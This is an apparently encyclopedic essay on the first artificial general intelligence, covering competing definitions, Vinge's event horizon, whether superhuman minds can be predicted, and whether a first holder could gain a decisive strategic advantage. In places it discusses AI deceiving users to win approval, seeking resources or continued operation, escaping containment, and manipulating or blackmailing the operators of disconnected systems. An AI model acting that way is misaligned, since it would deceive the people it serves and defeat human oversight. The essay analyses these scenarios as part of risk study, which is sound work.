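# The first artificial general intelligence: what could follow from it, and why that is hard to foresee

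## What is meant by the first AGI and by an event horizon

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one. Some writers expect that whoever builds the first one will gain power over everyone else. Others expect an "event horizon", a point beyond which humans cannot predict the future because minds greater than theirs shape it. Many people hold both ideas, but the two are hard to reconcile, because a detailed account of what the first AGI would do for its owner is a prediction about events beyond that point.

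Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper and suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title. The term has since spread from a small group of researchers to company missions and investment pitches, and people now use it to mean different things.

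### Competing definitions of AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that this wording does not specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision the system may need, or what it may cost. OpenAI has not clarified these points since. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define AGI.

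Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure AI systems against human cognition instead of human jobs. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose to test a system on each and compare its results with those of a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They set no pass mark, so the threshold could be high or low. A system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match nearly everyone in it. The laboratory's leaders also differ on what counts as AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs it, says AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that humans have, "And I mean all", according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. Shane Legg distinguishes a "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people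 typically do, from a "full AGI" that could also produce new scientific theories or symphonies, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and practised forecasters, uses a much stricter standard. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

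Whether GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, counts as an AGI depends on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, gives each a weight of 10%, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-5 scored the full 10% for mathematics and another 10% for reading and writing, but nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has just learned. Its total was 57%, so it is not an AGI by the paper's definition, though someone who requires only that a system outdo an educated adult on many cognitive tasks could call it one.

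Aguilera Briones ran the same kind of comparison for the generative systems of 2024 and 2025. He found that they qualified as AGI only under a definition based on task performance. He could not determine whether they met OpenAI's definition because he lacked evidence on how much labour they could replace. He chose and scored the definitions by himself, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it.

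The stricter wording also affects who counts as first. A system that does most paid work on its own but costs ten times as much as the people it replaces would meet OpenAI's definition but not the Forecasting Research Institute's. The same is true of a cheap and brilliant system that a company keeps for its own use, since nobody can buy it. The survey's definition therefore excludes a secret AGI, the case that worries people most about a first holder.

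Generality is also different from level of ability. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* illustrates this with examples from conversations with AI researchers. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, needs both generality and high ability. The classic arguments for an event horizon concern superintelligence, and they apply to AGI only on the further assumption that AGI soon leads to superintelligence.

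### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no well-defined value, as with 1/x at x = 0. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Von Neumann appears to have had ordinary technical progress in mind rather than superhuman machines.

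In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

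In the essay *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, quotes von Neumann and Good but disagrees with both. Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thinks that without it the progress von Neumann described would bring only a glut of technical riches. He also objects to Good's view, arguing that a machine with such intelligence would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

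His own thesis is that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence is "a point where our old models must be discarded". He supports it mostly by analogy. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations even faster would be as far removed from human history as humans are from other animals. He adds that science-fiction writers like himself who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

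Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running at higher speed. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of a different quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. He expected the strong kind to be the better guide to what comes after. It is less clear that the weak kind would make the future unpredictable, since people have some idea of what a great many fast, capable humans could do. There are arguments on both sides about whether either kind would prevent prediction.

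### Three claims under one name

People had come to use "singularity" in so many ways that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted the uses into schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
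| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human will make a future different in kind | Predicting such a mind takes an equal mind, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement, and the ascent runs quickly to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

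The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, past the creation of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This forecast contradicts the event horizon because it assumes that humans can foresee what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because progress would stop following Moore's law once machines did the research. An intelligence explosion and an absolute event horizon also contradict each other, since "the ascent will be fast and will end in superintelligence" is a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon.

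Smooth curves and the horizon conflict only from the threshold onward. Before it, a person can consistently use both, as Vinge did. He concluded from the trend in computer hardware that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he declined to say what would follow. People still confuse the two claims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity" and described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. He was describing accelerating change, whereas Vinge had reserved the word "singularity" for the horizon.

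The strong form of the explosion depends on *k*, the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement leads to. If *k* is below 1, the chain ends after an average of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total, which is two when *k* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *k* stays above 1, the chain grows until something outside it, such as a physical limit, stops it. Good's argument gives a reason to think that *k* is above zero, but not that it exceeds 1, because each further improvement may also be harder to find than the last.

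### The date, the recognition and the aftermath

"Nobody can see past AGI" may mean that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, that nobody will know when it has arrived, or that nobody knows what will follow. A person can be confident about one of these questions and think another can't be answered.

The most familiar uncertainty about the first AGI is when it will arrive. Good predicted his machine for the twentieth century, which ended without it, and the period Vinge predicted ends in 2030. Much of the spread in current estimates comes from differing definitions. Legg gives even odds for his minimal AGI by 2028, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey names 2050 for a far stricter standard, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human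 workers, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, though the two descriptions sound nearly alike. The date also matters in practice. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which someone would have to forecast before the promise could bind.

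The first AGI would be harder to recognize than it seems. Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise perhaps even the researchers who took it, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters". AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay prompted by a 2025 OpenAI model that some commentators were already calling AGI, makes the fullest case against a visible threshold. It contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which had an unmistakable test of success, an explosion, and changed world politics at once. AGI would have neither property. People care about AGI for its effects but have to define it by properties of the system, and the effects depend heavily on how firms and governments use the system. On this view, only hindsight can settle whether a given system was AGI. The dispute of September 2026 is consistent with this view. Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president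 claimed that the model GPT-6 Astra was AGI, but neither named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Vinge offered a date for the event but claimed no knowledge of what would follow. AI as Normal Technology denies that anyone could date it, but is fairly confident that businesses would need many complementary innovations before they could use the system well, and that these would take years or decades however fast laboratory research moves. Accepting that the first AGI cannot be recognized therefore does not settle whether its consequences can be foreseen.

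### What people expect to follow

The first holder is the company, state or coalition that controls the first AGI while rivals have none. Its lead is the time a rival needs to reach the capability the holder has now. The same lead in time can mean very different gaps in capability. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months puts the holder ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). A six-month lead is then a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough for one actor to dominate all others militarily and economically.

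Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion by what people expect from such a lead:

- **Dominance.** The first actor with sufficiently advanced AI uses it to speed up AI research, so that its lead grows instead of closing, and then to build weapons against which rivals have no defence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the clearest case.
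- **Extinction.** The same acceleration happens, but humans lose control of the resulting superintelligence, and the species dies out or loses its say over its own future for good. Yudkowsky holds this view, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, have warned of the same danger.
- **Replacement.** AI takes over some or most human tasks and spreads broadly as earlier technologies did. States, markets and the balance of power survive. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is the typical holder, and AI as Normal Technology belongs here too.

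Most of these differences come from two disagreements. The first is about whether AI research done by AI will speed up enough to turn a small lead into one that nobody can overcome. People who expect dominance or extinction mostly think it will. LeCun and others think it won't, often because they don't expect present methods to reach AGI. The second is about whether people can control an AGI, a condition that Good attached to his 1965 account of an ultraintelligent machine. Those who expect dominance think the builders will solve this problem in time, and those who expect extinction think they won't. If the builders fail, the term "first holder" is misleading, because nobody would control the AGI.

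Few people fit neatly into one category. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of a "durable advantage" for democracies that lead in AI, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including through misuse, at 10 to 25%, and described a future of cured diseases and rapid growth within a recognisable political order. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge such overlaps. They also have a position of their own. Two of the four work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and their paper ends with a call for urgent international coordination. Their replacement category is correspondingly loose, covering both people who expect modest change and people who expect machines to do nearly all the work.

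Several kinds of evidence bear on these disagreements, and each can mislead. An argument like Good's is only as strong as its premises. A formal model states the premises exactly, but its numbers have to come from outside the model. Historical cases have known outcomes, but all of them involve technologies that could not do research on their own successors. Forecasts and exercises record what people believe or would do. A forecaster may expect a rapid ascent because Good's argument persuaded her, and anyone who then treats her forecast and the argument as separate evidence is counting the argument twice. Measurements concern actual systems, though GPT-5's 57% depended on a decision to give memory storage the same weight as mathematics. The events of 2026 are the most direct evidence and the least settled, and for many of them the first account came from a company with a financial interest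 in how people interpreted it.

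## Can people predict what a more capable mind will do?

The argument for an event horizon has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Once minds more capable than humans exist, their choices will shape the future.
2. Predicting what a mind will choose takes a mind at least as capable.
3. Humans therefore cannot predict the future that follows.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at its level. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that anyone who could predict every move could play those moves and be as good as the program. When Deep Blue's programmers built it to play better than they did, they gave up the ability to foresee its moves.

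### How far the premises hold

More capable minds do not necessarily control everything around them. Humans are far more capable than bacteria, yet bacteria thrive everywhere and keep evolving resistance to antibiotics. The physicist Michael Nielsen made this comparison in 1998 to argue that superintelligent machines might not dominate human life. Vinge replied that humans and superhumans could plausibly share the same space, or that the machines might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where data could travel faster. He added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still stay in human territory. It is safer to weaken the premise and assume that such minds would shape much of the future, but not determine all of it.

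The chess argument is sound if prediction means naming every move in advance and without help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes the qualification "without machine aid", which matters because someone with a second copy of Deep Blue can usually find its next move by running the copy. Predicting only some moves takes much less skill. When an opponent captures a grandmaster's queen, even a beginner can often guess that the grandmaster will take back. Arbital also makes an exception for very simple, closed domains. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, and greater intelligence can't improve on it.

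People can also fail to predict what equally capable minds will do. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes the argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although their brains were the same. The earlier people lacked knowledge. This weakens the link between prediction and intelligence, but it also gives a separate reason to expect surprises. A system that made discoveries very quickly could produce a future that nobody foresaw, even if a human could have had each of its thoughts.

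### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

The argument's conclusion is about the future as a whole, but the chess example is about single moves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, separates the two by imagining Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two men apart by their moves. He would guess that either player's next move would be the one that looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief.

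Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A 200-point gap gives 0.76, a 400-point gap 0.91 and an 800-point gap 0.99. None of these figures contains any information about which move comes next. Suppose that an observer is good enough to guess half of the stronger player's moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting forty in a row is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. The same observer can expect the stronger player, with an 800-point advantage, to score 99 points in a hundred games.

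In what Arbital calls Vingean uncertainty, an observer who becomes more convinced of a system's ability becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of where they will lead. Suppose she plays against the chess program Deep Blue and, at every turn, assigns a probability to each of its legal moves. She also plays against RandomBlue, which draws its moves at random from those probabilities. Her predictions for each turn are the same for both players, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, so her confidence about the result does not come from her guesses about the moves. A move she thought unlikely suggests that Deep Blue has found something she missed, whereas from RandomBlue it is probably a blunder.

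Outside chess, too, results can be easier to predict than actions. A visitor to an unfamiliar city cannot predict a single turn that a local friend will take on the way to the airport, but can be confident of arriving. One reader objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that this is not strange, and gave the example of a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The objection makes the event horizon less plausible, since if results are easier to predict than actions even for a thermostat, there is no obvious reason why this should change above the human level.

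### What the observer has to know

All of these predictions depend on knowing the goal. People know that Kasparov wants to win, that the friend wants to reach the airport, and what temperature someone set the thermostat to, but they may not know an AGI's goal. Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases people know a system's goal only roughly, or in terms as abstract as "make the world better". They can try to infer it from the system's past results, but the same results may fit several goals. For example, an assistant that has always pleased its users might be pursuing their interests or their approval, and its behavior would differ only when it could win approval by deceiving them.

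A known goal may also leave out most of what people care about, including how the goal is reached. A passenger who is sure of reaching the airport, for example, may still wonder whether the driver will run red lights. There are countless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and Yampolskiy thinks the great majority are unsafe or have bad side effects.

The winner is also hard to predict when opponents are evenly matched. When the rating gap is zero, *E* is 0.5, however strong both players are. An observer who knew that two equally able AGIs were competing for the same market could predict fierce competition, but not which one would win.

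### The 1998 debate

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technology. The critics Hanson gathered mostly objected to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas Vinge was used to critics who doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence.

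Hal Finney responded to a popular analogy that superhuman minds will be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond insects (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He argued that insects probably understand nothing, so the comparison has to be about something they can do. A butterfly behaves as though it had a simple model of the world, in which it finds flowers, rests when it needs to and avoids large animals. This model also works for humans, since some of them try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches prosper alongside people without understanding human society. Humans might likewise be able to predict superhuman minds in a few respects that matter to humans, but not in others.

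The analogy is only partly reassuring, because natural selection adapted insects to life among large animals over millions of years, whereas people would be meeting superhuman minds for the first time. Even a butterfly whose evolved instincts make it flee a net has no warning of a pesticide.

Hanson argued that any mind with human-level cognition could understand more advanced minds at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, but would draw on an enormous amount of unconscious work to make its decisions. Such a mind would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

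Vinge was prepared to defend a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In a later talk, he likewise described what lies beyond the singularity as less knowable and predictable than what came before (Vinge, 2005). Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, had little objection to the milder wording and concluded that the real dispute was about speed. Most people would accept that a billion years of progress might lead to an unimaginable world. But Vinge expected superhuman machines within decades and a comparable transformation within a few years of their arrival, and Hanson saw no analysis that supported this.

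Hanson also thought the economy would keep limiting the pace of change. Finney had suggested that laboratories might soon produce new ideas far faster than society could use them. Hanson replied that this had long been normal in economic growth, since people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice. Nielsen looked for limits in physics. Vinge had once suggested that superhuman minds could attain any goal a human could state and objectively measure, but he conceded that Nielsen had found good counterexamples. For instance, relativity appears to rule out faster-than-light signals, and quantum mechanics rules out a device that copies an unknown quantum state.

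Vinge's milder claim is easier to defend, but it does not support the original conclusion, because a future can be less predictable than the past and still be partly predictable. In the exchange with Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge still made predictions, ranking several scenarios by likelihood. He put a very abrupt transition through networks of small computers first and a failure to manage the complexity of software second.

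Another participant, Michael Lorrey, argued that the horizon moves with the observer, because people whose intelligence increases can see further ahead. Vinge agreed that "horizon" would be the better word for someone who became superhuman. He preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and doubted that a person who went through it would still be the same person. Lorrey's point applies on a smaller scale to the first AGI, because its holder could use it to make forecasts and might therefore see further ahead than rivals without it.

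### Subgoals that many goals share

People may be able to predict some of the steps a system will take towards its goal without knowing what the goal is. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for many purposes, so systems with very different goals may all seek them. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence. Arbital illustrates the idea with a giant alien machine. Someone who found superconducting cables in it could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

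The probability that a system pursues a subgoal *s* is the sum of P(*g*) × P(*s* | *g*) over every goal *g* it might have. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals, and only eight of them would lead the system to acquire resources. The observer can then be 80% confident that it will acquire resources, even though she gives each goal only a 10% chance. But if she has reason to put 90% of the probability on the other two goals, her confidence falls to 10%.

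The thesis therefore depends on which goals developers are likely to produce, and counting all conceivable goals equally is little help in working that out. It also depends on how a system pursues its goal. Deep Blue would have played better with more processors, but it never tried to obtain any because it could only choose among chess moves. A system with a limited task may have little use for more resources once it has finished, and for some systems the risks or other drawbacks of acquiring them will outweigh the benefits. The thesis is most convincing for a system that has an open-ended goal, plans far ahead and can act freely in the world. Even then, it predicts what the system will tend to seek but not how, since a system that wants more computing power could buy, earn or steal it.

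Yampolskiy goes much further, claiming that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, and that these goals all reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. He states this in a few lines without deriving it. The claim is also an unusually confident prediction about superintelligence, given that his paper is about why such predictions fail.

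### What the impossibility proofs establish

The main result of Yampolskiy's paper is a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

This is the chess argument in general form, and it has the same scope. Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of such a system, and he accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. The proof doesn't cover predictions of results, since someone can know that Deep Blue will win without knowing how to play like it.

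The theory of computation sets more rigorous limits on prediction. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a checker *H* could do this, a programmer could write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D* itself, then runs forever if *H* predicts that *D* will stop and stops if *H* predicts that *D* will run forever. *H* is wrong in either case, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever produces a particular output.

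*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It assumes that a superintelligence would contain a program that includes every program that can run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. The program's input might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating such a program, which the paper concludes is infeasible in theory and in practice.

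These results rule out a procedure that gives the right answer in all cases, but they do not show that people will fail in a particular case. For example, anyone can see that a program that only counts to ten will stop. Turing's theorem also allows a checker that rejects every program it cannot settle, including some harmless ones. Engineers can also limit themselves to designs they can prove something about, but an AGI able to write and run its own code would be hard to confine to such a design.

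The theorems apply equally to ordinary software, so they don't place a horizon at AGI either. People have relied on software for decades without a general method of predicting it. Anyone arguing for an event horizon has to explain why prediction would become so much worse once machines reach a certain level of ability.

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility comes closer to the practical problem. Some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what happens at step one million is to run the first million steps. However, Israeli and Goldenfeld, whose work Yampolskiy cites, found that some irreducible processes become predictable at a coarser level of description. They studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals without the small-scale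 detail. Even if there is no shortcut for predicting the details of a world with AGI, its large-scale behaviour might still be predictable.

### Which features of the aftermath have limits

The firmest limits on what a more capable mind can do come from subjects that people already understand well. No chemist, however intelligent, can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemical reactions leave the nuclei of atoms unchanged. Faster-than-light travel is probably beyond any mind too, though the evidence from astronomy is weaker. Nobody has found signs of alien civilisations, and their absence would be harder to explain if such travel were possible.

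Such limits still allow a very wide range of outcomes. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 debate, predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The laws of physics allow this, but the forecast reveals little about what will happen in the first year.

Human psychology has no known comparable limits. It is complex and only partly understood, and people have often been surprised by how others manage to manipulate them. No one can list the inventions and strategies that depend on undiscovered facts, either. The event-horizon argument is strongest in these areas, although a system need not be more intelligent than humans overall to be unpredictable. Yampolskiy notes that a less capable AI could also produce strategies nobody expected if it searched possibilities that people find hard to explore.

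Bostrom thought more detailed forecasts might be possible. If several independent systems were competing, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. If one superintelligence prevailed, its values would determine what it did with the world, and its creators could influence those values. An observer could then learn a good deal about the future by asking who was likely to build it and what they wanted.

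People can predict the system's behaviour from its builders' aims only if the builders succeed in giving it the goals they intend. In that case, people would be judging what a company or government wants, which they have long experience of doing. This would still be difficult, because organisations conceal their aims and may adopt new ones when they gain new powers. If the builders fail, observers have to rely on physical limits and the subgoals the system is likely to have.

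## What the first holder could do with its advantage

At most, a lead in AI could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to dominate everyone else. Bostrom discusses this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A holder with this power might use it and fail, or might be too cautious or too ethical to try. The United States did not try to conquer its rivals while it alone had nuclear weapons.

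### How large a lead would be enough

In the book's fifth chapter, Bostrom compared the leading project's head start over the next one with the time taken by the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the transition takes hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. With a six-month lead and a three-week transition, for example, it would have a superintelligence for more than five months before its nearest rival began the transition. If the transition takes ten years, a project six months behind is 95% of the way through when the leader finishes. Bostrom therefore thought that several projects could advance side by side in a slow transition, with none far enough ahead to dominate. For a transition of months or a few years, he thought either outcome was possible.

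Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a slow transition could also produce a winner. He started from a prediction by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the arrival of advanced AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the whole world in 1910, which in chess means an expected score of 0.91. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster. A company could build such a lead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined, by using everybody's public research while keeping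 its own discoveries secret. He put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo admits that he is no historian, but he found a more serious problem in his own argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 50 a year, they need two years to catch up. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the same 100 ideas give the leader only about ten weeks. He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, just as public discoveries help both projects, the gap in seconds shrinks.

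He concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a slow transition could produce a winner. He thought a company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage to win. A reader asked whether power depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, which would make the growing distance between the cars the relevant measure. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be the better model.

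Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead to dominate their rivals. If successive levels of AI capability are numbered, it may take level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15, and a rival at level 29 might still be able to resist. They point out that people who expect a winner often imagine one level that beats everything below it, even the level just before. They expect the leader to have trouble opening a wide gap. If more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Rivals can also copy or steal the leader's models, or sabotage its work. And the leader might lose control of an AI that advances very rapidly.

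They say none of this is conclusive, because AI systems might find more efficient training methods quickly enough to offset the diminishing returns, or help companies secure themselves against theft. So they make only a modest final adjustment to a simple table of payoffs. The value of racing while the other side holds back drops from 4 to 3, which is also the value when neither side races.

### Many copies doing research

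Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that a leading project could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. At the upper end, 10 billion copies working five times human hours would equal 50 billion human workers. Each copy might also do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day.

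If these copies worked on AI itself, they could start the feedback loop that Good described. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could then mean the difference between roughly human-level and substantially superhuman systems (*Situational Awareness*, 2024, quoted in Amadori and colleagues). The research route matters more than the others because its results would strengthen all of them.

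The estimate assumes that an AI system does as much work per unit of computation as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more computation, there would be 10 million copies instead of 10 billion, which is still far more researchers than any company employs. But the copies would have to share their chips with the experiments, since testing a new training method means training something with it. A holder that buys its chips also depends on suppliers, who can refuse to sell or can sell to its rivals as well.

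Theft is the other weak point. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge that present security cannot stop a state from stealing the weights. They cite a five-level security scale whose top level requires resisting the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states. AI companies generally rank at level 2 or 3, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to bring them to level 4 or 5.

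Stealing the model would not make the thief equal to the holder. A thief with a tenth of the holder's chips could run only a tenth as many copies, and would need people able to improve the stolen model while the holder kept improving its own. Repeated thefts would keep the gap smaller than a single theft would.

Rivals can also narrow the gap without breaking in, by training their own models on the answers of the holder's model, which is called distillation. The holder could prevent this by never selling access to its AGI, but it would lose the revenue. Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that investors, a parent company or a government might fund such secrecy for about five years. He pointed to DeepMind, which was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year.

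### Cyber operations

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), lists the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" first. Its example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computer defences that a single attack would leave the enemy unable to respond in kind. Mitre says AGI might make this possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

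Such an attack would have to succeed against many different systems at nearly the same time, before the defenders could recover, so the attacker would need a large lead in hacking. Rivals with somewhat weaker AI could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is unknown whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage once both sides have powerful AI. They also note that even states with leading cyber forces have rarely managed severe and well-targeted damage in wartime. This record is only a limited guide, because those states relied on scarce human specialists, and an AGI would remove that scarcity.

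Defenders can also disconnect their most important systems from outside networks. James Fearon, a political scientist, recommends this for nuclear command systems in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He admits that he does not know what anyone could do about an AGI that got around the disconnection by manipulating or blackmailing the people who run the systems. But he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in a world where an AGI could manipulate or blackmail anyone, including national leaders.

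### New weapons

Aschenbrenner makes the strongest military claims. He expects superhuman hacking and billions of drones, and thinks armed forces without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. Amadori and colleagues list other possibilities that writers have raised, including biological weapons, tightly coordinated drone swarms, and machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy. They also cite *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, which compares a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

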